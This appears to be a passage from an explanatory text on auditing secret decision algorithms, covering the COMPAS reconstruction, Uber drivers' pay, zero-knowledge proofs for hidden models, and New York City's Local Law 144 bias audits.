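Northpointe's guide for practitioners included the equation for the violence score but left out the weights. The equation multiplied age, age at first arrest and three summaries of the person's history by separate weights, then added the results. If the equation was right, each extra year of age would lower the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tested whether it did, using ProPublica's data and some probation records.

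The researchers could not solve for the weights directly because they lacked the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use. Instead, they looked at the lowest score at each age. Someone with no earlier arrests and the most favourable answers should get nothing from the other parts of the formula, so their score should show the contribution of age alone. If the guide's equation was right, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve that fell steeply among the young and then flattened. For violence, the estimated score fell by 0.205 a year up to about age 22, but by only 0.026 a year after 48.

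ProPublica's model grouped people by age (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and did not account for differences within each group. On the curve that Rudin and colleagues estimated, the contribution of age to the violence score falls by 0.92 between ages 18 and 24, nearly as much as the 1.09 it falls between 25 and 45. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so ProPublica could have attributed to race some of what was due to age.

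Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race improved the predictions only slightly. In their most accurate model of the general score, the typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal record.

This is a reasonable criticism of ProPublica's statistical model, but it isn't proof that COMPAS worked the way Rudin and colleagues supposed. They assumed, among other things, that only the two age variables could lower a score, and they admitted that only the designers could check their hypotheses. Including race also slightly improved every one of their models. They did not refute the error rates, but they showed that a model based on age alone is just as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.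 Unequal errors can therefore arise without any use of race, though they still affect defendants.

The critics also made mistakes. In their 2018 draft, Rudin, Wang and Coker wrote that ProPublica had assumed a linear effect of age. They corrected this to three age groups in the final version. They were also surprised to find that COMPAS seemed to depend very little on criminal history. After they had put a great deal of work into their reconstruction, Northpointe pointed out that its software counted arrests, whereas they had counted charges. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) reports that switching to arrests improved the reconstruction and showed a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history.

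Northpointe also replied that the equation in its guide was "clearly informal" and left out how the software transformed the variables. Rudin and colleagues answered, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" The two sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Outsiders had often written that COMPAS used 137. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* said that its risk assessment used six, while Rudin and colleagues counted up to 26 for the violence score. They may have partly been counting different things, because a single term in the guide's equation can summarize a dozen questions.

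Publishing the complete formula would have settled how age affected the score, how many inputs there were and whether race was one of them. It would also have helped people check their own scores. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose case Rudin and colleagues describe, found a mistake in his COMPAS form after he had lost his parole hearing, but he could not show that it had changed his score. The formula would not have settled which definition of fairness to use or revealed the error rates, which depend on who the defendants were and what they did later. ProPublica had to collect that information, and Rudin and colleagues could find fault with its analysis only because it published its data and code. The guide's equation shows that a partial disclosure can mislead people who take it seriously.

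### Reconstructing Uber drivers' pay

Unlike the sheriff's records, most companies' records are not public. But in Britain and the European Union, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, and researchers can combine the copies. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, using the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, which covered more than 1.5 million trips.

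Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based partly on factors it does not disclose. Drivers could no longer see what passengers paid, and Uber barred them from asking.

Each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files. The files had no trip number linking a fare to a payment, so the researchers matched the two by time and checked their reading of the columns with drivers. For about a year, the column that had contained the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else, so they had to leave that period out of their analysis of Uber's share.

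After the change, Uber still kept an average of 25% of the fare, as it had told the press, but its median share rose to 29%. It kept more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others, and it tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares. As a result, the amount it had left after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 for each hour of driving. An accurate label giving Uber's average share would have shown none of this. Around the start of 2025, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average.

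The researchers also trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for predictions worse than that. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, so what drivers had learned about which trips paid well was no longer much use. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay evidently still followed a pattern, but a new one.

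Binns and colleagues did not recover Uber's rule, and an accurate prediction can leave much of a rule unknown. Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". To find out whether Uber pays drivers differently for the same trip, researchers would need to know what it would have paid another driver. They also cannot tell how much dynamic pricing contributed to the fall in average hourly pay, from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation in the following year, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may also have changed. The study covered only 258 volunteers out of about 100,000 UK drivers.

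### Whether testers find what they expect

As Stoyanovich and Goodman feared, a tester can easily confirm a suspicion by choosing convenient cases. Someone who suspects that the hiring ranker favours group X could compare B, from X, with G, from Y. G did better on both the test and the interview, yet B got through and G didn't. The ranker rejected G because of experience, but the comparison makes it look like discrimination. A pair of applicants matched in everything but group would have shown that group made no difference.

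None of the investigations above measured how often testers mislead themselves in this way, but they suggest that choosing cases is only part of the problem. ProPublica started from everyone the county had scored in two years, and its weak point was how its model handled age. In *black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe, an algorithm auditor rejected the charge that black-box auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb, and said that they use all the historical data they can get. That is a good defence against selective testing, but it would not have prevented ProPublica's mistake, and it works only if the company, or a regulator with power over it, hands over the data.

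The study of Uber was at greater risk of bias because its researchers worked closely with a campaigning organisation, and drivers who suspected that Uber was taking more than 25% helped choose the questions. The researchers still reported that Uber's average share was 25%. They also looked for differences in hours and experience between the drivers who gained and those who lost, and found no clear ones. A study design that can produce unwelcome results, and researchers willing to publish them, probably protect against bias better than neutrality does.

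Several features of these studies make it harder for testers to find only what they expect:

- Matched controls, as in Perel and Elkin-Koren's clips, rule out most other explanations for a difference.
- Predicting cases that played no part in building the model, as Binns and colleagues did with later years, exposes a rule that fits only the data it came from. Equivant made a similar point in 2018, when it objected that researchers had probably developed and tested a rival two-question scale on the same sample.
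- Publishing data and code lets opponents look for errors, and they have more reason to look than the tester does.

Testers can also report every rule that fits instead of the one they prefer. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici did something close to this for COMPAS in 2019, when they considered all the models that approximated it well and found those that depended most and least on race. The last row of the hiring table has the same purpose. An applicant who knows only the order should report the test's weight as between 0 and 0.83 rather than as a single figure.

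### Legal risks

Three applicants who share their marks and solve equations run little legal risk, but someone who submits invented applicants will probably break the website's terms of service, which often forbid false information. The company can then close that person's accounts or sue for breach of contract.

In the United States, testers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. According to IPKat, Perel said in 2017 that tinkering might count as unlawful intrusion and called for a safe harbour for research. US courts have since reduced this danger. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed the audit designs for online platforms, and several other researchers challenged the act because some of them wanted to test job websites with invented profiles. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court ruled that this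 would not be a crime under the act, even if it broke a site's terms of service. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition covers security flaws, so a test for discrimination may not qualify. None of these changes prevents a company from suing a tester for breach of contract.

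Copyright law can also hinder reverse engineering. Uploading a clip with copyrighted music may infringe copyright unless the owner agrees. American law forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, with exceptions for purposes such as encryption research.

According to Samuelson's *Freedom to tinker*, people have traditionally had considerable freedom to tinker under trade secret law, and less under copyright law. The 2016 US trade secrets statute explicitly excludes reverse engineering from the improper ways to learn a secret. But an employer who licenses the hiring ranker may have signed a contract that forbids reverse engineering.

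Secrecy is a bigger problem for people who ask for the rule than for people who try to infer it. When Viacom sued YouTube for copyright infringement, a court refused to make YouTube hand over its source code. In Wisconsin, reports that use COMPAS must warn the judge that the company has kept the weights secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies and agencies can use worries about trade secrets and gaming to hide decisions that serve their own interests. They propose using a system's pattern of errors and its outcomes across groups to decide when the law should require disclosure despite these worries. Under such a test, evidence like ProPublica's error rates could help force a vendor to publish its formula.

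The drivers' method avoids most of these risks because the company itself has to supply the data. It is still slow, because Worker Info Exchange, which collected the drivers' files, often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers before platforms complied. Binns and colleagues therefore want regulators to require more openness as well, and cite access to large platforms' data under the EU's Digital Services Act as an example. A job applicant can request their own marks and score, but the equations need marks and scores from at least three people.

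## How zero-knowledge proofs verify a secret system

If the vendor of the hiring ranker supplied a zero-knowledge proof, an applicant could check, without seeing the formula or anyone else's scores, that the same formula had scored everyone. The vendor would first have to record the formula and the applicants' data using another cryptographic tool, a commitment, so that it could not change them later.

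### Sealing a file

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The vendor runs a file, such as its scoring formula, through a public mathematical procedure that turns it into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. According to Kroll and colleagues, the string is typically 128 or 256 bytes long, however long the file is. If the vendor later reveals the file and a number called the opening key, anyone can repeat the procedure and check whether it gives the published string.

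The procedure must be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the file from the string. It must also be binding, meaning that the vendor cannot find a different file and key that match the same string. A vendor that prints its commitment in Monday's newspaper therefore cannot switch formulas on Tuesday, after seeing who has applied, and claim that the new one was its original choice.

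Hiding depends on the opening key, a long random number that the procedure mixes in with the file. Suppose the vendor left out the key and the file contained only the hiring ranker's three weights. If the weights were whole hundredths that added up to 1, there would be only 5,151 possible sets. A competitor could run each set through the procedure and see which one gave the published string.

A commitment alone is not enough, because the vendor may have sealed a meaningless file or may refuse to reveal the key. Kroll and colleagues note that a court would then know that the vendor had misbehaved, but not how. If the vendor does open its commitment, it gives up its secret. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems by letting the vendor prove facts about the file while it stays sealed.

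### Proving something about a sealed file

Cryptographers call the party with the secret the prover and the party who checks the verifier. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, list the three properties that a zero-knowledge proof must have:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, even a prover who cheats has only a negligible chance of getting it accepted.
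- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true, even by departing from the procedure.

A simplified proof for the hiring ranker has all three. Suppose the weights are public and the vendor hides only the marks and scores. Each mark is out of 100, and the score out of 1,000 is 5 × test + 3 × experience + 2 × interview, so A's score is 5 × 82 + 3 × 95 + 2 × 70 = 835. The vendor publishes a separate commitment to each of the 24 marks and eight scores. With the kind of commitment it uses, anyone can take the commitments to several hidden numbers and compute the commitment to their weighted sum.

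Let an applicant's error be the score that the formula gives minus the score that the vendor recorded. Every error should be zero. The verifier picks a large random number r and computes the commitment to

error(A) + r × error(B) + r² × error(C) + … + r⁷ × error(H)

The vendor then opens this one commitment and shows that it contains zero.

An honest vendor always passes. If any error is not zero, the expression is a polynomial in r of degree at most 7, so at most seven values of r can make it zero. The verifier chooses r from 2⁶⁴ values, so its chance of picking one of those seven is less than one in two billion billion. The vendor must commit to its numbers before it learns r, or it could choose errors that cancel out. The verifier sees only a total of zero, which reveals nothing about anybody's marks.

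If the weights are secret as well, the formula multiplies hidden numbers by each other, and the proof needs more steps. The vendor can also produce the proof without waiting for a verifier to pick r. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard technique for this, the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which turns the exchange into a single proof that anyone can check alone. In effect, the vendor computes r from the commitments, using a fixed rule that scrambles them too thoroughly for the vendor to steer the result.

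### One rule for every applicant

For each decision, Kroll and colleagues use commitment A to seal the rule, B to seal the inputs and C to seal the outcome. The vendor then proves that the rule in A, applied to the inputs in B, gives the outcome in C. People who have received decisions can compare their copies of A. If the copies are identical, the same rule decided all their cases.

The vendor of the hiring ranker would publish its commitment to the formula before the vacancy opened. Once it had the marks, it would commit to them and give each applicant the key to open their own. It would then commit to the scores and prove that they follow from the formula and the marks, and that the four shortlisted applicants have the highest scores. In a lawsuit, a court could still order the vendor to open all the commitments, and would know it was seeing the original formula and data.

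This would have exposed the favour shown to F. The altered score of .760 does not follow from F's marks, so the vendor could not have produced a valid proof for that shortlist.

Committing to a rule early makes it harder for an agency to target individuals. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that wants to audit a particular person and writes its selection rule around the details of that person's return. If it had to commit to the rule well before the returns came in, it would have to guess those details. An early commitment also shows whether an agency uses the software that a regulator approved. In American elections, officials have often run updated voting software instead of the certified version.

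Besides consistency, a vendor can prove that its rule does not use a certain input, such as gender, or that an applicant's score would have been the same with the gender reversed. More generally, Kroll and colleagues explain that a vendor can prove any property that a second program can check. This second program is public, and the vendor proves that the secret rule would pass its check.

### A visa lottery that outsiders can check

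Kroll and colleagues' main example is the lottery the US State Department used to award 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The department grouped entrants by country of birth, put each group in a random order and took a certain number from the top of each list. For the 2012 lottery, it at first announced wrong results because of programming errors and lax management. Some entrants also suspected that the draw favoured people the government liked. This suspicion could endanger winners at home, where others might see a visa as a reward for secretly helping the United States.

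Publishing the program would not have let anyone verify the winners. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would have got different winners. The department also could not publish the list of entrants, because many of them did not want it known that they had applied.

A seed makes the draw reproducible. It is a short random number from which the program computes all the other random numbers by a fixed rule, so anyone who runs the same program with the same entries and seed gets the same winners. But whoever chooses the seed can rig the draw. If one entrant in a hundred wins, an official could make a friend win by trying about a hundred seeds.

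The department can prevent this by doing things in the right order:

1. Before the lottery opens, it publishes commitments to its program and to a secret random number.
2. When entries close, it commits to the complete list of entries.
3. At a public ceremony, somebody draws a second random number, for example with numbered balls.
4. The program combines the two numbers into the seed and runs the draw.
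5. The department publishes the winners with a proof that the committed program, entries and secret number, together with the public number, produce this result.

The department commits to its own number without knowing the public one, so it cannot control the seed. Because it has already committed to the entries, it also cannot rearrange them to suit the seed. Entrants can contribute their own numbers too if they distrust the ceremony. A winner could then show suspicious neighbours that the win was due to chance, without anyone learning who else had entered.

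The department could still add entries that belong to no real person and, if one of them won, give the visa to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove a list contains no such entries, and they point to research on secure electronic voting for methods.

### Choosing what to prove

The vendor of the hiring ranker can now prove that one formula, fixed in advance, scored all eight applicants, and that the applicants' group was not an input. The impact ratio is still 0.33, because the applicants from X averaged .79 on experience and those from Y averaged .43. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) likewise points out that removing a sensitive attribute from a learned model's inputs does not remove the bias, because other attributes may be correlated with it.

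Stoyanovich and Goodman objected that proofs help only people who know what to look for, and Kroll and colleagues largely concede this. They say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy, and that a program can perfectly match a specification that is unlawful or unwise. They leave policymakers to decide which properties matter.

The objection is weaker than it looks, though, because somebody also has to choose what goes on a label. An Ingredients panel tells recruiters that experience decides the ranking, even if they haven't asked, only because its designers chose to include that kind of information. A regulator could likewise choose what vendors must prove. If it required proof of the impact ratio, the vendor would have to commit to each applicant's group and let a public program count the selections. The result would be 0.33, and the vendor could hide it only by refusing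 to supply a proof. Until a regulator sets such requirements, vendors will tend to prove whatever makes them look good, such as the easily proved claim that their system does not use race or sex.

### Turning a model's arithmetic into a provable statement

The hiring ranker's formula was easy to prove things about because it contains only whole numbers, additions and multiplications. Neural networks use fractions, and functions that are neither sums nor products. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how to convert them into that form.

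Their system first multiplies each fraction by a large scaling factor and rounds the result to a whole number. It must also prove that each later rounding is correct, or the vendor could round in whichever direction helped it. For example, to turn A's 835 points out of 1,000 into a score out of 100, rounding down, the vendor proves that 835 = 10 × 83 + 5 and that the remainder, 5, is between 0 and 9, which together rule out any score but 83.

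Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying long lists of numbers by tables of weights. These are sums and products, and the prover can cover a whole table with a few random checks like the one with r above.

Comparisons are harder to prove because the proof uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a huge prime number p. In this arithmetic, −15 is the same as p − 15, so "less than zero" has no meaning. The usual solution is a lookup table. To prove that D belongs above E, the vendor shows that the difference between their scores, 750 − 735 = 15, appears in a public table of the numbers from 0 to 1,000. If the vendor had put E above D, the difference would be p − 15, which is not in the table. The same method works for the functions inside a neural network, using a table that lists every possible input beside the correct output.

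The vendor can save a lot of effort by proving that an answer is right without proving how it found it. For the hiring ranker, it only has to show that the sorted list contains the same eight applicants and that none of the seven differences between neighbours is negative, rather than prove each step of the sorting. Zhong and colleagues use this principle throughout. They find certain limits on the model's behaviour through a computationally intensive search outside the proof, and use the proof only to check that those limits hold.

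The proof applies to the rounded model, which can differ from the original. The difference was under 1% in most of Zhong and colleagues' tests, but it reached 12.6% for a tiny network with coarser rounding.

### Proofs of fairness

Yadav and colleagues' method issues a separate certificate to each person. The certificate gives a distance, ε, and guarantees that the model would make the same decision about anyone, from any group, whose other attributes are within ε of that person's. In their tests, models they had deliberately trained to be less fair had lower values of ε.

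The certificate's value can be hard to interpret. If the hiring ranker is treated as a rule that invites everyone who scores above 0.74, the value depends only on how far an applicant's marks are from the cutoff, because the rule ignores group. It would be 0.15 for A, 0.02 for D and 0.21 for H. H has the lowest score of the eight applicants but would get the best fairness certificate.

In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) prove that the difference between two groups' selection rates stays below a public limit, which is closer to the impact ratio. For the hiring ranker, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. They were concerned about vendors who get a certificate using easy test cases, or who show the auditor one model and use another on customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall that Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software behaved differently during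 emissions tests.

In this procedure, the vendor first commits to its model and proves that the difference is small on its own test data. This took 156 seconds for a dataset of 45,222 people. When a customer later gets a decision, the auditor receives a commitment to the customer's data and the decision. This step takes about a quarter of a second. From time to time, the vendor proves that the difference was also small across all the real decisions. The auditor then picks some of these decisions at random, and for each one the vendor proves that the committed model made that decision for that customer.

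If the vendor has falsified enough records to move the difference by ε, and the auditor checks ν decisions from each group, the chance that the vendor goes undetected is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. With 3,800 decisions checked from each group, a vendor that shifted the difference by one percentage point would go undetected at most about five times in a billion. The number of checks needed does not grow with the number of customers, so the method suits a large lender better than an employer with eight applicants. Eight decisions are few enough to check in full.

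For large models, even a few thousand such checks take a long time. Zhang and colleagues avoid them by proving a fact about the model's weights without running the model on anybody. For example, in the hiring ranker, applicants from X scored on average .3625 higher than those from Y on experience, .025 lower on the test and .1375 lower on the interview. The difference between the groups' average overall scores is therefore 0.3 × .3625 − 0.5 × .025 − 0.2 × .1375 = .069. This calculation requires the weights and the group averages, which might come from a census, but no individual's data.

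A neural network is not a weighted sum, so for networks Zhang and colleagues can prove only an upper limit on the difference in selection rates. The limits are very loose. A difference between two selection rates can't exceed 1, but for three networks trained to predict income, the proven limits were 98, 57 and 55, while the actual differences were 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the limits as relative scores for models with the same design, and in this test the limits ranked the three networks correctly. But the third network had far less disparity than the second and almost the same score, so a regulator could not use these scores to set a meaningful threshold.

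### Proofs of training and explanations

Other systems prove facts about how a model was trained. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents *ZkAudit*, in which a developer commits to a training dataset and the finished weights, then proves that honest training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then submit any program that takes the data and weights as inputs, and the developer returns its result with a proof. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, possible uses include searching the training data for copyrighted works and looking for signs of censorship. The developer must reveal the model's architecture, meaning its general layout, but not the weights.

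*ExpProof* (2025) covers explanations of single decisions. It uses LIME, a popular method that makes random changes to a person's data, records the model's decision on each altered version, and fits a simple formula to the results. A bank that controlled the random changes could repeat the process until it got an innocent-looking explanation. Under *ExpProof*, the bank must commit to the source of randomness and the model's weights beforehand, then prove that it calculated the explanation correctly. The proof does not establish whether LIME explains the decision well.

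Researchers have also studied rankers that millions of people use, including Twitter's recommender, which Scaramuzza and colleagues list among the models in this literature. But a proof about a researcher's copy of a model doesn't show which model arranged a user's own feed. To show that, the platform would have to commit to the model it runs and supply a proof with each feed.

### What proofs cost

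Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes far more computing than the original calculation. Zhong and colleagues put the factor at 100 to 1,000 for their larger networks. The table gives figures for some of the systems above and for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves that a language model gave a particular answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Meta's Llama-2-7B.

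| Source | What the proof establishes | Parameters | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | One person's fairness certificate | about 100 | 70 s | seconds | 0.04 MB |
| Zhong and colleagues | Same decision for all similar inputs | 2.9 million | 226 to 334 s | 10 to 14 s | 17 to 32 MB |
| Zhang and colleagues | Limit on the difference between groups | 25 million | 51 s | 3 s | 648 MB |
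| Zhang and colleagues | Limit on the difference between groups | 47 million | 343 s | 16 s | 1,175 MB |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | One answer from a language model | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s | 0.18 MB |

The rows are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues used one core of a laptop, whereas zkLLM runs on graphics processors. Zhong and colleagues timed a version of their system without the zero-knowledge part, which they expect to add only a little time. Zhang and colleagues' largest proof is about six times as large as the model would be at four bytes per parameter. They chose a method that produces proofs quickly, and say that other methods would produce smaller ones.

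Progress in proving the outputs of language models has been very fast. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. By November, *Sable* (2026) had proved answers from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token (a word or part of one), so a proof for a 1,000-token CV would take between 15 and 24 seconds with this model. At zkLLM's rate, the same proof would take about 16 minutes.

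*Sable* does not yet hide the model's weights, and part of its advantage comes from a newer graphics processor. But the paper also describes FlashProve, which does include zero knowledge and has proved answers from a much larger model at a similar rate, 0.56 picoseconds. FlashProve's model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the rate is based only on those. Zero-knowledge proofs have therefore worked on models larger than one somebody might use to screen job applications. At rates like these, the proofs for 500 such CVs would take two or three hours on one graphics processor with a 32-billion-parameter model, which is slow compared with the screening itself but hardly prohibitive.

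Training remains much harder to prove, because it repeats the model's calculations over an enormous amount of text and changes the weights as it goes. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving the operations that the paper covers took 131 seconds for a sample of only 512 tokens. Committing to the weights took roughly another half hour.

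Some methods need less computation but provide weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes that the vendor commit to every intermediate value in a calculation and then reveal the values along a path through the network. The client can check the path in about 12 milliseconds but also sees the weights along it, so the method is not zero-knowledge.

A proof can also reduce an auditor's work. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies an auditor who wants to know, within a margin g, how often a model's output has some property. Working alone, the auditor has to evaluate on the order of 1/g² outputs. If the vendor evaluates them all and the auditor checks its claims with an interactive proof, the auditor needs only about 1/g evaluations. For a margin of one percentage point, this is roughly 100 instead of 10,000, ignoring constant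 factors.

The auditor must still collect all 10,000 cases, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no interactive proof can avoid this when the cases come from the real world. The proof therefore saves a lot of work when experts must judge each output by hand, as when recruiters mark CVs again to check the software. It saves little for the hiring ranker, because running the formula takes almost no computation and the hard part is finding thousands of real applicants. If a program generates the cases, the auditor also needs only about 100 cases, but learns only how the model treats invented applicants.

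### Data that nobody has checked

A proof starts from the data in the commitment and cannot show whether they are true. Suppose that the person who favoured F, instead of changing the score, had raised F's experience mark from .55 to .74 before the vendor committed to it. The formula would then give F a score of .752, just ahead of D's .750, and the vendor could prove that result correct. As with the altered score, only F could notice, and F would have no reason to complain.

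It would help if the mark came from somebody with no interest in the outcome, such as a former employer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that can establish which source a program got its data from, but not whether the source is right. For example, a program that fetches New York's weather from a website can prove that the site reported rain, but the report could still be wrong.

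The data may also be accurate but leave people out or, as in the visa lottery, include people who do not exist. If the vendor dropped G and H to make its figures look better, G and H could find out, because they would never receive a commitment to their marks. This check would not reveal invented applicants. Suppose the vendor added eight of them to group X and gave them all low marks. The shortlist would not change, but the selection rate for X would fall from 3 in 4 to 3 in 12, the same as the rate for Y. The vendor could then prove an impact ratio of 1.

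Every proof also depends on assumptions that it does not prove, for instance that the software that produces and checks it has no faults. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore treat proofs as evidence for an auditor to assess, not as a finding that a system complies with the law. For the hiring ranker, the auditor's main job would be to confirm that there were eight applicants and that their marks were correct. Cryptography cannot confirm these facts, so the auditor may need to telephone former employers.

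## What the law makes vendors publish or have checked

An outside auditor usually needs the vendor's or employer's consent to get the scores of everyone who applied for a job. Lawmakers can change this by giving outsiders a right to the information, requiring companies to hire an auditor, or requiring them to publish results they would rather keep private. New York City's Local Law 144 is the most useful case for comparing disclosure with verification, because it requires both for the same hiring tools and several teams have checked whether employers comply.

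### New York City's law on hiring tools

The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool.

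The summary gives the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each sex, for each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and for each combination of the two. It also gives the source of the data and the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

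If X and Y are the two sexes in the invented hiring ranker, the website would show the impact ratio of 0.33 and the selection rates behind it. The notice would list the test, experience and the screening interview. The employer would not have to publish the weights or reveal that experience decides the result. The law therefore requires a nutritional label's Fairness panel and part of its Recipe panel, but not its Ingredients panel.

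These duties fall on the employer. The city's guidance says that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool", although a vendor may commission one and its customers may link to that audit. Wright and colleagues explain that a city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. This is awkward for auditors, because the employer who hires them typically has no direct access to the vendor's model or training data.

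New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum for the impact ratio. In one worked example in the city's rules, an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. Under the law, an employer with this result has to publish it but may keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and a different city agency enforces them.

### What the required audits measure

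Auditors calculate the impact ratio in one of two ways. If the tool selects people, they compare the groups' selection rates. If it scores people, they compare "scoring rates", meaning the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. The median score in the hiring ranker is .7425, and the four people above it are the four on the shortlist, so both methods give 0.33. They agree only because the employer interviews exactly half of the applicants:

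| People interviewed | From X | From Y | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of scoring rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An employer that interviewed only two people would take nobody from Y, and an audit based on scores would not show it.

The auditor normally has to use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, but the city has not defined what counts as significant or as acceptable test data. Auditors are not allowed to infer anyone's race or sex, as the lender in Coots and colleagues' study did from borrowers' names. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole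 hiring process.

### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers decide whether the law covers their tools, and they do not have to report their decision. The first of the two tests in the rules is whether a computer determined, at least in part, which inputs to use and how to weight them. The invented ranker fails this test if a person at the vendor chose the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so an employer could use it in New York without an audit. If software had learned the same weights from records of past hires, the law could apply, even though all eight applicants would get the same scores.

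The second test is how heavily the employer relies on the tool. The law applies if the employer uses nothing else, gives the tool's output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that gives the ranker's score and a manager's opinion equal weight, and never lets the score overrule the manager, is exempt. Outsiders cannot tell how much the manager's opinion counted. Wright and colleagues observe that two companies can use identical software and have different duties.

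### How many employers comply

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 to see what a determined job seeker could find. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each site. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample represents professional jobs better than others. After removing mistaken finds and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

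An employer that posted nothing may have broken the law, may use no such tool, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Only 26 employers answered the team's emails, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York.

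Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below four fifths, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, people who carry out these audits said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining would be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, whereas a rejected applicant could use a low published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were holding back bad results, but they found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below four fifths.

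If this explanation is right, the duty to publish weakens the duty to audit. An employer that expects a bad audit result has a reason to treat its tool as exempt. It might not have that reason if the results went only to a regulator.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, compiled a larger collection. The city keeps no central list, so they spent hundreds of hours searching, and by November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below four fifths.

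This finding is compatible with only nine of the 386 ratios being low. A full audit has 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations. If each ratio independently had the same 2.3% chance of being low, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios probably reflect chance in small groups rather than bias in the tool.

Missing data are a bigger problem for anyone trying to interpret the audits. Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits reported such gaps. Several were missing this information for far more people than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the gaps could matter. If *a* people from a group applied, *s* of them were selected, and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

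s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

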